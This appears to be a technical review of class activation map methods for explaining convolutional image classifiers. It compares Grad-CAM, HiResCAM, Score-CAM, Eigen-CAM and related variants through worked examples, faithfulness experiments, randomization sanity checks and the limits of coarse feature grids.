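*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) introduces XGrad-CAM and starts from two requirements. Each channel's total on the map should equal the drop in the class score when that channel is removed, and the whole map should add up to the class score. XGrad-CAM approximates both by averaging each channel's gradients, giving more weight to more active cells. *Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) measures the drop in class score directly by removing one channel at a time, without using gradients. *LayerCAM*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, weights each cell separately, partly so that maps can also be drawn from earlier layers, which have finer grids.

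Score-CAM enlarges each channel to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it. The class score of this masked image then determines the channel's weight. VGG-16 has 512 channels, so a single map takes 512 extra passes through the network. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) justify the extra computation in *Score-CAM* with an example in which Grad-CAM gave three channels weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The channel with the highest weight marked an animal's head, but masking the image with that channel raised the class score the least.

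*Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) arranges the feature map as a matrix with one row per cell and one column per channel, then projects each row onto the matrix's first singular vector, v, the direction that captures the most activation. The projection equals Σ_k v_k A^k, so it is still a weighted sum of channels, although *MetaCAM* treats it as an exception to the general form. Its weights, however, don't depend on a class. As *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) points out, Eigen-CAM can't produce class-specific maps, while Grad-CAM can produce a map for every class.

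### A duck beside a goose

Suppose a network ends in global average pooling (GAP) and one linear layer, and its last feature map has 2×2 cells and two channels. The photograph has a duck in the top-left cell and a goose in the top-right. Channel 1 responds to feathers and has the values [[4, 2], [0, 0]]. Channel 2 responds to long necks and has the values [[0, 4], [0, 0]]. The "duck" weights are 1 for feathers and −0.5 for long necks. The channels average 1.5 and 1, so the duck score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

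| Map for "duck", up to a constant factor | Duck's cell | Goose's cell | Bottom cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM, Ablation-CAM | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LayerCAM, Grad-CAM++ | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0 |

The first four methods agree because only GAP and one linear layer follow the channels. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* proves that they coincide in any network with this structure. For Ablation-CAM, the agreement depends on dividing each drop in class score by the channel's total activation, as in the table of formulas. Some implementations divide by the original class score instead, which would give the duck's cell a 6 and the goose's cell a 1.

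LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ drop the neck channel because its gradient is negative, so the goose's feathers stay on the map without that channel to cancel them out.

For Eigen-CAM, the first singular vector is about (0.79, 0.62). The duck's cell gets 4 × 0.79, or about 3.2, and the goose's cell gets 2 × 0.79 + 4 × 0.62, or about 4.0. The map therefore peaks on the goose, although that cell adds nothing to the duck score overall. Deleting both of the goose's values would leave the score at 1, while deleting the duck's cell would reduce it to 0.

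Score-CAM's weights depend on how the network scores the masked images, so the channels alone don't determine its map. But the softmax makes every weight positive, so long necks can't count against "duck". If the feather channel has weight a and the neck channel has weight 1 − a, the map's value is 4a at the duck's cell and 2a + 4(1 − a) at the goose's. The peak is on the duck only if a is more than two-thirds, which requires the image masked with the feather channel to score more than about 0.69 higher than the one masked with the neck channel.

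In networks with more layers after the channels, even the first four methods can produce different maps. For example, a channel might have activations of 4, 2, 0 and 0 and gradients of 0, 1, 0 and 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.25 and gives the cells 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. XGrad-CAM gives them 1.33, 0.67, 0 and 0, and LayerCAM gives them 0, 2, 0 and 0. The Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM maps both peak on the first cell, where a small change would not affect the score.

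### Measured disagreement

In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) compared five methods on the same classifiers and images. They trained networks to recognize polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall, in colonoscopy images, then drew maps for 1,000 other images that came with a mask of the polyp. Their main analysis used the 172 images to which the selected network, an EfficientNet-B0, gave a calibrated polyp score of at least 0.90. One of the methods, HiResCAM, weights each cell separately like LayerCAM but keeps negative gradients. The centre baseline is a fixed blob in the middle of every image.

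| Map | Peak outside the polyp, 172 images | Peak outside the polyp, 1,000 images | Mean IoU, 1,000 images | Mean drop in class score after deletion, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.6% | 76.4% | 0.126 | −0.359 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2% | 79.6% | 0.130 | −0.370 |
| XGrad-CAM | 54.7% | 72.2% | 0.134 | −0.600 |
| HiResCAM | 5.8% | 40.2% | 0.219 | 0.321 |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.1% | 45.4% | 0.269 | −0.192 |
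| Centre baseline | 47.1% | 51.9% | 0.253 | – |

Grad-CAM++ peaked outside the polyp in 62.2% of the 172 images and Eigen-CAM in 4.1%, so in at least 58% of the images Grad-CAM++ peaked outside the polyp and Eigen-CAM inside it. The classifier's score was above 0.90 in every one of these images. Someone who checked a few Eigen-CAM maps would conclude that the network relies on the polyp, while someone who checked Grad-CAM++ maps would probably conclude that it often doesn't.

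The ranking also depends on the measure. Across all 1,000 images, HiResCAM's peak was on the polyp more often than Eigen-CAM's, but the brightest 20% of Eigen-CAM's map had the higher IoU with the mask. Deletion produced a third ranking. When the researchers replaced the pixels in the brightest 20% of each map with an average colour, the polyp score rose on average for four of the five methods. Deleting random pixels lowered the score by 0.562, more than deleting the pixels picked out by any of the maps.

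The methods didn't keep the same ranking across networks either. The researchers trained three architectures three times each and repeated the test on the same 172 images. Grad-CAM's peak missed the polyp in 10.5% of images with one trained network and in 93.0% with another. HiResCAM's miss rate ranged from 2.3% to 65.7%, and Eigen-CAM's from 4.1% to 25.0%.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of layer. EfficientNet-B0 ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM should produce the same map when applied to its last feature map. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco took their maps from the "final convolutional block", but EfficientNet-B0 has one more convolution after its last main block. If they used the feature map before that convolution, the layers after it weren't all linear and the methods could differ. Moving one layer later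 would then have removed the disagreement between these three methods. If they did use the last feature map, the disagreement must come from a difference in the software.

The polyp masks can't show which map was right about the classifier. Of the 721 polyp images used for training, 702 showed polyps that doctors had dyed and lifted, while the masked images showed ordinary ones. All 18 false alarms in the test set were images of dyed tissue at the edges of a removed polyp. The network may have learned to respond partly to dye or other traces of the procedure. A map that peaks outside an ordinary polyp might therefore correctly show that the classifier relied on something other than the polyp.

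Bany Muhammad and Yeasin compared variants on ImageNet, where they measured top-1 localization error in percent.

| Network | CAM | Grad-CAM | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 67.19 | 71.16 | 53.02 |
| VGG-16 | 57.20 | 56.51 | 47.67 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.37 | 75.29 | 55.07 |
| GoogLeNet | 60.09 | 74.26 | 46.28 |
| ResNet-101 | 48.34 | 64.84 | 55.26 |

Eigen-CAM has the lowest error of the three on four networks, and CAM has the lowest on ResNet-101. But CAM and Grad-CAM should give identical results on the last three networks, which end in GAP and one linear layer, and their errors here differ by 14 to 20 points. Selvaraju and colleagues reported an error of 60.09 for both on GoogLeNet. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin copied CAM's figures, but not Grad-CAM's, from an earlier paper, so the two rows probably reflect different software, layers or thresholds. These choices can evidently affect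 the error as much as the choice of variant does.

The comparison also favours Eigen-CAM because the other methods' errors include every image that the network misclassified, while Eigen-CAM doesn't use a class, so its errors count only bad boxes. Grad-CAM's boxes failed in about 38% of the images that VGG-16 classified correctly, compared with 47.67% of all images for Eigen-CAM. Objects in correctly classified images may be easier to localize, so these figures don't show that either method is better.

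Eigen-CAM does not use the predicted class, yet its maps produced an acceptable box in about half of all images. ImageNet photographs usually have one main object, and the strongest activations tend to fall on it whatever class the network predicts. In one of Bany Muhammad and Yeasin's examples, VGG-16's top prediction was "dogsled", with a probability of 0.543, but the Eigen-CAM map highlighted a collie. A good box is therefore weak evidence that a map shows why the network made a particular prediction.

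Wang and colleagues tested whether maps mark the parts of an image that the classifier needs. Using VGG-16 and 2,000 ImageNet images, they kept only the half of each image that a map marked as most important and measured the network's confidence in the class. "Average drop" is the mean percentage loss of confidence, with gains counted as zero. "Average increase" is the share of images for which confidence rose.

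| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.8% | 19.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5% | 18.9% |
| Score-CAM | 31.5% | 30.6% |

Grad-CAM++ does slightly better than Grad-CAM on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. Score-CAM is clearly the best on both measures, but it has an advantage because its weights are set by masking the image and checking the score, which is very close to what the test does.

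### The argument from disagreement

Researchers in explainable AI call conflicts like these the disagreement problem. The evidence a classifier used for a given class in a given image is the same whichever map someone draws. If one map places the main evidence on the duck and another places it on the goose, at least one of them is wrong. Someone who has drawn only one map doesn't know whether it is the wrong one, so they can't conclude that the classifier used the duck just because the map highlights it.

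The argument doesn't rely on masks or on a theory of what the classifier does, so it can't show which maps are wrong, and it doesn't imply that all of them are.

Variants can sometimes disagree and all be correct, because they measure different effects on the score. Suppose a photograph shows a duck's bill and feathers, and either alone would bring the duck score to its ceiling. Changing either one slightly has no effect, so a gradient method gives both a weight of zero. Removing either one also has no effect, so Ablation-CAM does the same. Score-CAM gives both a high weight, because an image that shows only the bill or only the feathers still gets the full score.

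The maps differ on the duck and the goose for a similar reason. The goose's feathers raise the duck score by 0.5 and its neck lowers it by 0.5. CAM shows each cell's net contribution, which is zero for the goose. LayerCAM shows only the contributions in favour, so the goose appears in its map. Eigen-CAM shows where the network is most active.

If the variants measure different things, each map supports only claims about what it measures. When an Eigen-CAM map highlights a duck, the network is strongly active there, but that activity might have nothing to do with the answer "duck". The published names and colour scales don't make this clear, and a user who sees the duck highlighted will probably take it as the reason for the answer, whichever variant produced the map.

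The reply also doesn't cover every conflict. In the channel with gradients of 0, 1, 0 and 0, Grad-CAM and LayerCAM are both meant to show where the channel supports the class. Grad-CAM peaks on the first cell only because it averages the gradients, which hides the fact that the gradient there is zero. That is an approximation error, and if we excused it as the answer to a different question, we could excuse any error the same way. XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM also both estimate the effect of removing a channel, so where they differ, at least one estimate is wrong.

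Some of the questions these methods address also have no definite answer. LayerCAM's map depends on which contributions are positive, but adding the same weights to every class can change that while leaving all of the classifier's probabilities the same. If every class gets an extra 0.5 on the neck channel, the duck weights become 1 and 0, and CAM gives [[4, 2], [0, 0]]. LayerCAM gave this same map for the original network, so the original CAM and LayerCAM maps are also the CAM maps of two networks that classify every image identically.

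*Finer-CAM* (2025) deals with some of this by explicitly comparing the target class with similar classes and suppressing the features they share. In a simple version with one rival, the map explains S_duck − γ S_goose, where γ sets the strength of the comparison. If "goose" has a weight of 0.8 for feathers, γ = 1 reduces the duck's feather weight from 1 to 0.2, and the duck's cell falls from 4 to 0.8. Raising γ narrows the map from a coarse outline of the object to the details that separate the two birds, so a user can get two different maps from one method and know why they differ. Only γ = 1 removes the ambiguity about weights added to every class, because any smaller γ leaves part of the added weight in place.

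### What agreement would show

Two methods sometimes agree only because their formulas are nearly equivalent on a particular network. In a supplement to the Ablation-CAM paper, Desai (2020) reports that Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM perform almost the same on ResNet-50. That network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so the two methods should give nearly the same map there, and the result adds no independent support for either.

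The variants also all combine the same channels. Suppose the photograph shows only the duck on smooth water, and every channel is zero except in the duck's cell. Any variant that produces a map for "duck" will then peak on the duck, and so will any that produces a map for "canoe", if any channel counts in favour of "canoe". Such agreement shows that the network is active at the duck, but not that this activity led to its answer.

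Variants can also share errors. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau found in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that seven of eight variants highlighted part of an image that their classifier could not use. *MetaCAM* combines several variants into one map. This should help when their errors are unrelated, but an error that most of them share would remain in the combined map.

Agreement between variants does rule out the explanation that the result depends on a particular choice of weights. Agreement is more informative when the maps also change with the class. If Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM all peak on the duck for "duck" and all move to the boat for "canoe", the shared channels can't explain the move, because they are the same for both classes. The later layers must be treating the two regions differently. Eigen-CAM can't be used for this test because its map never changes with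 the class.

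## Whether the map marks only what the classifier used

When two maps contradict each other, telling which one is wrong requires knowing independently what the classifier used. This is hard to determine for a whole trained network, but takes only arithmetic for a single channel with two cells.

### What averaging the gradients hides

Suppose both cells have the value 4, and the final layer multiplies the left cell by 1 and the right cell by 0. The class score is 1×4 + 0×4 = 4, and no change to the right cell can affect it. The gradients equal the weights, 1 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5 and multiplies both cells by that average. Its map is therefore (2, 2), which puts half of the brightness on the right cell even though that cell contributed nothing to the score.

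Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced the problem to the averaging step and removed it. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and only then adds up the channels:

M_c(i, j) = Σ_k (∂S_c/∂A^k_ij) A^k_ij.

In the example this gives (4, 0), which is correct.

Averaging can also hide evidence. If the weights were 1 and −1, Grad-CAM would average them to 0 and produce a blank map, while HiResCAM would give (4, −4) before any ReLU. Because Grad-CAM uses only one weight per channel, it can scale a channel's pattern or reverse its sign, but it can't otherwise change the pattern.

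*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower limit on the worst-case error of Grad-CAM's weights. When the activations change slightly, the score changes by roughly the sum of each change times its gradient, and using a map's weights in place of the gradients should give the same result. In the first example, raising the right cell by 1 leaves the score as it was, but the calculation with Grad-CAM's weights gives a rise of 0.5. Grad-CAM in effect uses the same flat spatial pattern for every channel and changes only its scale. The paper proves that the worst-case error of these weights is never smaller than that of the best single pattern, and that the two errors are equal only if the flat pattern is already the best. HiResCAM keeps every gradient, so it has no error of this kind.

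### What HiResCAM guarantees

HiResCAM provably marks only what the classifier used when it is applied to the last convolutional layer and a single fully connected layer follows. In such a network, each cell of each channel has its own weight for each class, and that weight is the gradient of the class score with respect to the cell. The cells of the HiResCAM map therefore add up to the class score, apart from the bias. A positive cell raised the score by the amount shown, and a cell at zero made no net contribution.

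Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for other networks, including AlexNet and VGG-16, which have several fully connected layers. On these networks, HiResCAM, like other gradient methods, can leave out evidence that is sufficient on its own, such as the duck's bill or feathers in the earlier example. For sensitive uses, they recommend either CAM on a network built for it or HiResCAM on a network that ends in one fully connected layer. The guarantee applies to the class score, so it doesn't remove the ambiguity that softmax leaves in the maps of single classes.

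To compare the two methods on trained networks, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that one fully connected layer followed the channels without GAP. They trained both on image-level labels from Pascal VOC 2012 and drew maps for the 1,449 validation images. Across classes and networks, the mean distance between the Grad-CAM map and the cells' true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, as the proof guarantees. The averaging error therefore occurs in trained networks, but we can't infer from these distances how often it would mislead someone, because they have no natural scale.

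Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the objects slightly better. With the best threshold for each method, class and network, its mean IoU with the object masks was 31.8 on the ResNet and 29.4 on the DenseNet, compared with 29.1 and 28.9 for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without telling them which method made each map. In 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose it in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%. They also usually found the Grad-CAM maps bigger and smoother.

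The researchers' explanation is that averaging spreads the map beyond the places the network used, and that the extra area often happens to lie on the object. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found a similar pattern with another network on 1,401 Pascal VOC images. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped more with the objects' boxes (an IoU of 37.75%, against 34.81% for HiResCAM), although HiResCAM's peak fell inside a box slightly more often (91.36% against 89.01%).

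Grad-CAM averages gradients across each feature map, so if its map covers a duck from bill to tail, part of that coverage may come from the averaging rather than from what the classifier used. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with the object should never be used to test whether a map is faithful. If a network recognizes trains by the tracks, a faithful map marks the tracks, and its overlap with the train, measured as intersection over union (IoU), is low.

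Grad-CAM can mark areas outside the object. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans in which a network predicted a lung abnormality and HiResCAM marked the lungs, but Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might reject the network for a mistake it hadn't made. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### A network that can't use the bottom of the image

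Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the maps on a network for which they knew part of the right answer in advance. They removed VGG-16's last pooling layer, which left a final feature map of 256 channels with 14×14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they held every weight attached to the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training, so only the top five rows could affect the network's output.

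The pixels that can't affect the answer cover a smaller area than the disconnected cells, because each cell's receptive field extends well beyond the square the cell covers on the map. The researchers traced the connections back through the network and found that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not influence the answer. They call this strip the dead zone.

The network still classified images well. After training on ImageNet, its top-5 accuracy was 87.0% and its top-1 accuracy 66.5%, compared with 90.4% and 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the loss was small because objects in ImageNet photographs are centred.

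They then made two sets of 100 images, with one image for each of 100 animal classes. In STACK-MIX, the top 170 rows come from one ImageNet photograph and the bottom 54 from another photograph of the same class. The join is obvious, so for STACK-GEN they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on another of the same kind, and cropped the result so that one of the two lay mostly in the dead zone. For each image they drew the map of the predicted class and computed

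μ = ‖map in the dead zone‖ / ‖whole map‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. A faithful map would score 0. A uniform map would score √(54/224), or about 49 when multiplied by 100 as in the table.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
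| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Opti-CAM, which the earlier comparisons didn't include, searches for the channel weights that give the masked image the highest class score. Every method except HiResCAM marked part of the dead zone, for the same reason as in the two-cell example. These methods give each channel a single weight, so they also highlight the lower animal if it activates the same channels as the upper one. Eigen-CAM scored slightly above a uniform map. It ignores everything after the feature map, so its map can't reflect that the lower rows are disconnected.

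μ compares norms and doesn't give the share of a map's brightness in the dead zone, so a map with a score of 22.7 has only about 5% of its squared values there. It also doesn't record where a map peaks, so the Grad-CAM maps may usually have peaked on the upper animal. But μ leaves out some errors, because several of the disconnected rows of cells lie above the dead zone. Any brightness that Grad-CAM gives those rows also comes from averaging, but it doesn't count towards the score.

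HiResCAM got a perfect score by marking nothing the network couldn't use, but it also left out some pixels the network could use. Its gradients are zero in all nine disconnected rows, so its map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image. The receptive fields of the connected cells extend into much of that area, so the network could use pixels there.

Ordinary networks have no such strict boundary, so the experiment can't show how much of a typical Grad-CAM map is wrong. It does show that a map can highlight an animal that had no effect on the answer, even when the network is accurate and wasn't trained to deceive. Other researchers have shown that a network can also be trained to produce misleading Grad-CAM maps.

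### The theorem for untrained networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a small network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature map are zero, and all other weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value of every cell, including those in the lower half, has a lower bound that is positive unless the image patch under the cell is completely black. This bound grows with the brightness of the patch and the number of filters. Grad-CAM therefore tends to mark any place with some activity, whether or not the later layer uses it.

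The theorem is about the expected value of the map, which is an average over random weights. Reversing the sign of every weight in the linear layer reverses the sign of the map before the ReLU, and the two sets of weights are equally likely, so in a random network a cell is as likely to be negative as positive at that point. The average ends up above zero because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM isn't automatically zero in parts of the image the network can't use, but it doesn't show that a particular map will be bright there.

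It also applies only before training. The researchers cite studies in which some networks' weights stay close to their initial values during training, but a trained classifier's weights are generally not random. The evidence for trained networks is the VGG experiment.

### Where the averaging fault can't occur

Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each channel, which loses information only if those gradients differ. In a network that ends in global average pooling (GAP) and one linear layer, they are identical at the last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both reduce to CAM there. Draelos and Carin therefore had to remove GAP from their ResNet and DenseNet before the two methods could differ.

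This reply covers many of the networks in use, and it also limits the reach of the theorem. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend their choice of a single linear layer by noting that this design has been dominant since ResNet. But a ResNet averages each channel before its linear layer, so it can't exclude one part of its last feature map by giving that part zero weights, as the masked network does with the lower half.

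The reply doesn't apply to VGG-16 or AlexNet, which Grad-CAM's inventors used for much of their early evidence. It also fails if someone draws the map from an earlier layer, for instance to get a finer grid, because more convolutions then lie between the map and the score. This may be why Grad-CAM and HiResCAM disagreed in the polyp experiment.

### Covering and deleting parts of the image

A more direct way to find out what a network uses is to cover part of the image and see how much the score changes. The paper that introduced Grad-CAM did this patch by patch for 2,510 images from Pascal VOC 2007 and compared the results with several kinds of map using rank correlation, which is 1 when the two methods rank the patches in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

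| Map | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

Guided Backpropagation traces gradients back to the pixels and discards negative values at each ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map to get finer detail.

The team took these numbers as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. The ranking supports that, but a correlation of 0.254 is low. Many patches that Grad-CAM ranked highly must have had little effect when covered, or many that it ranked low must have had a large effect. Some of the mismatch may come from the occlusion test itself, because covering a patch makes the image unlike anything in the training data, and covering one cue has little effect if another is enough for the classification. The correlation is good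 evidence that the maps are related to what the network uses, but it is too weak to support a conclusion about a particular bright spot in a particular image.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports an experiment that deleted pixels from 200 test images, starting with those Grad-CAM marked as most important. The probability of the predicted class fell about 2.6 times as fast as when pixels were deleted in random order. Restoring pixels in Grad-CAM's order also brought the prediction back much sooner. The paper treats these results as confirmation that the network relies on the highlighted region.

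Random deletion is an easy baseline, however. It removes wall, sleeve and hand in proportion to their area, so a plain blob drawn over the hand would probably beat it too. The test shows that the maps contain much of what the network needed, but it doesn't rule out that they also include regions the network ignored, which is the concern with Grad-CAM.

The same experiment included Grad-CAM++, whose maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while Grad-CAM's covered the whole hand and some of the area around it. Masking the images with the Grad-CAM++ maps reduced the network's confidence by an average of 97.4%, compared with 53.7% for the Grad-CAM maps. A broader map has an advantage in this test because it leaves more of the picture visible. But Grad-CAM also did better in the deletion test, which removes the same number of pixels for both methods. The neater maps were apparently less faithful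 here, whereas in Draelos and Carin's study the less faithful maps were those that people found more focused on the object. How convincing a map looks is therefore a poor guide to how faithful it is.

### Randomizing the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more basic requirement, that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. An edge detector fails this requirement because it can produce a convincing outline of a bird without using a network.

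They tested this in two ways:

- **Random parameters.** They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random ones, beginning with the last layer and working back to the first in 17 steps. After each step they compared the new map with the original. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks.
- **Random labels.** They shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

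Grad-CAM and plain pixel gradients passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the parameter test because their maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation with occlusion in the table above, so its randomization and occlusion results conflict.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the verdict suggests. One of the similarity measures was SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images patch by patch. On SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps from the randomized Inception v3 stayed about as close to its original maps as the maps from the two failing methods did to theirs. Smooth, coarse maps may score as similar on SSIM even when their details differ, but if so, Grad-CAM's pass depends on which measure is used.

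Later work gives mixed results. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM maps of diseased leaves became almost uniform after the classifier's head and final stage were randomized. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a less reassuring result on images of silicon wafers, where the Grad-CAM map was a nearly fixed blob and most of the apparent differences between classes came from the wafer showing through the semi-transparent overlay. Comparing maps without the photograph underneath avoids this problem.

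Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that LayerCAM's maps depended little on the classifier's weights, and that maps built from activations alone, like Eigen-CAM's, barely changed when the classifier's head was random.

### What a pass or a failure shows

Adebayo and colleagues intended their tests to rule methods out. If a map stays the same when the weights are random, it can't reveal what the weights encode. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes sensitivity to a model's parameters as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

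Even a failed sanity check can be hard to interpret. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that ImageNet photographs typically show one centred object. A random network may also respond mainly to that object, in which case its map should resemble the trained network's. They therefore joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided Backpropagation had failed on ordinary images, but in their examples it now passed, marking only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld didn't test Grad-CAM, but their argument applies to any map. They worry that the requirement may be so weak that most methods meet it when it is tested properly.

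Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems, one of which is that a method producing only random noise would get a nearly perfect result, because two maps of unrelated random numbers have almost no similarity on SSIM. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), another review, describes a later version of the test that averages over slightly altered inputs to make the maps more stable.

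The other problem is that randomizing the last layers leaves the earlier ones unchanged. If those layers respond strongly to a fish and hardly at all to the lake around it, random layers on top will probably still receive most of their input from the fish. Binder and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a single unit and show examples from VGG-16 in which the fish's outline stays on the map and the lake stays blank. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its shape, and a method whose map changes more isn't necessarily better. They also found that Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomization tests, clearly beat several gradient methods in an occlusion test. They advise using randomization only as a yes-or-no check for an effect, and not to rank the methods that pass.

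Grad-CAM passes the randomization test despite failing on the masked VGG. Its channel weights come from the network's gradients, so randomizing the network's parameters changes the weights and the map. The averaging fault is that Grad-CAM applies each weight to the whole channel, including cells that the later layers ignore. A randomization test can't detect this because it checks whether the map depends on the parameters, not whether the right cells are bright.

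## What a coarse grid can and cannot locate

A class activation map can mislead someone about where the evidence lies in the image even when every cell has the right value, because the cells are large and each one responds to pixels well outside the square it covers on the map.

### From 224 pixels to seven cells

Grids shrink mainly because some layers move their filters two positions at a time, which halves the number of rows and columns. Five halvings reduce a 224×224-pixel image to a 7×7 grid with cells 32 pixels wide, while four leave a 14×14 grid with cells 16 pixels wide. A smaller grid takes less computation and helps later layers respond to larger patterns. The network can usually name the object without the lost detail.

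To display the map, software enlarges it to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which makes each pixel a weighted average of up to four nearby cells. A 7×7 map enlarged to 224×224 has 50,176 pixels, all calculated from the same 49 numbers. Two photographs with the same 49 values get the same smooth outline even if the objects in them have different shapes, so the outline is not a tracing of the object, though it can look like one. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, warn that enlargement also introduces artefacts.

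Suppose a square object spans pixels 12 to 52 in each direction. On the 7×7 grid, the first cell borders are at 0, 32 and 64, so the best box made of whole cells runs from 0 to 64. Its IoU is 1,600/4,096, or 0.39, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5. On the 14×14 grid, the best box runs from 16 to 48 and has an IoU of 1,024/1,600, or 0.64, which is above the threshold.

Interpolating before applying the threshold loosens this limit, because the edge of the bright region can then fall inside a cell. For example, suppose the top-left cell of the 7×7 map is 1, the cells to its right and below it are 0.23, and all others are 0. If the software places each value at the centre of its cell, a threshold of 20% of the maximum gives a box from 0 to about 52, with an IoU of 0.59. But if the two neighbouring cells are 0.4, the box extends to 64 and the IoU falls back to 0.39. The box's edge depends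 on how strongly the neighbouring cells respond. That would reveal the object's edge if each cell's value were proportional to how much of the cell the object filled, but training doesn't require this.

In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Bolei Zhou's group attributed the original GoogLeNet's higher top-5 localization error to its 7×7 grid. Its error was 49.34%, against 43.00% for a modified version with a 14×14 grid. Classification doesn't explain the gap, because even among images where one of the five guesses named the right class, the original located the object in about 57% of cases and the modified version in about 66%. The paper's figures also give 62% to 65% for the modified VGG and AlexNet, which have 14×14 and 13×13 grids.

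But the modified network also had different final layers and extra training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the grid.

### What a cell responds to

A cell's receptive field grows with every layer. A cell computed by two layers of 3×3 filters depends on a 5×5 area, and the field grows faster after layers that halve the grid. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, calculated a receptive field width of 427 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,451 for ResNet-152. Both are much wider than a 224-pixel image, so almost any pixel can affect almost any cell.

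Pixels near the centre of a cell's receptive field influence the cell more than pixels near the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting the paths from each pixel to the cell. With two layers of filters three pixels wide, the five pixels in a row of the field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. As the number of layers grows, these counts approach a bell curve. In a simple stack of layers, the width of the curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. Luo and colleagues call the area with a noticeable influence the effective receptive field. In a network for labelling street scenes, its diameter was about 100 pixels before training and 150 afterwards, although the full field was 505 pixels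 wide.

A cell's effective receptive field is still much larger than its own square. Kim, Choi and colleagues measured how strongly each pixel affected the central cell of the 7×7 grid in several ImageNet networks, averaged over many bird photographs. The influence roughly followed a bell curve, with a standard deviation that ranged from 57 to 97 pixels across the networks. For ResNet-50, it was about 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically. If the curve is accurate, only about 5% of the influence within the image comes from the 32×32-pixel square that the cell covers on the map.

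*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports a similar result for ResNet-101 on images 1,024 pixels wide. A central area of 103×103 pixels, about ten times the area of one cell, accounted for just 20% of the influence.

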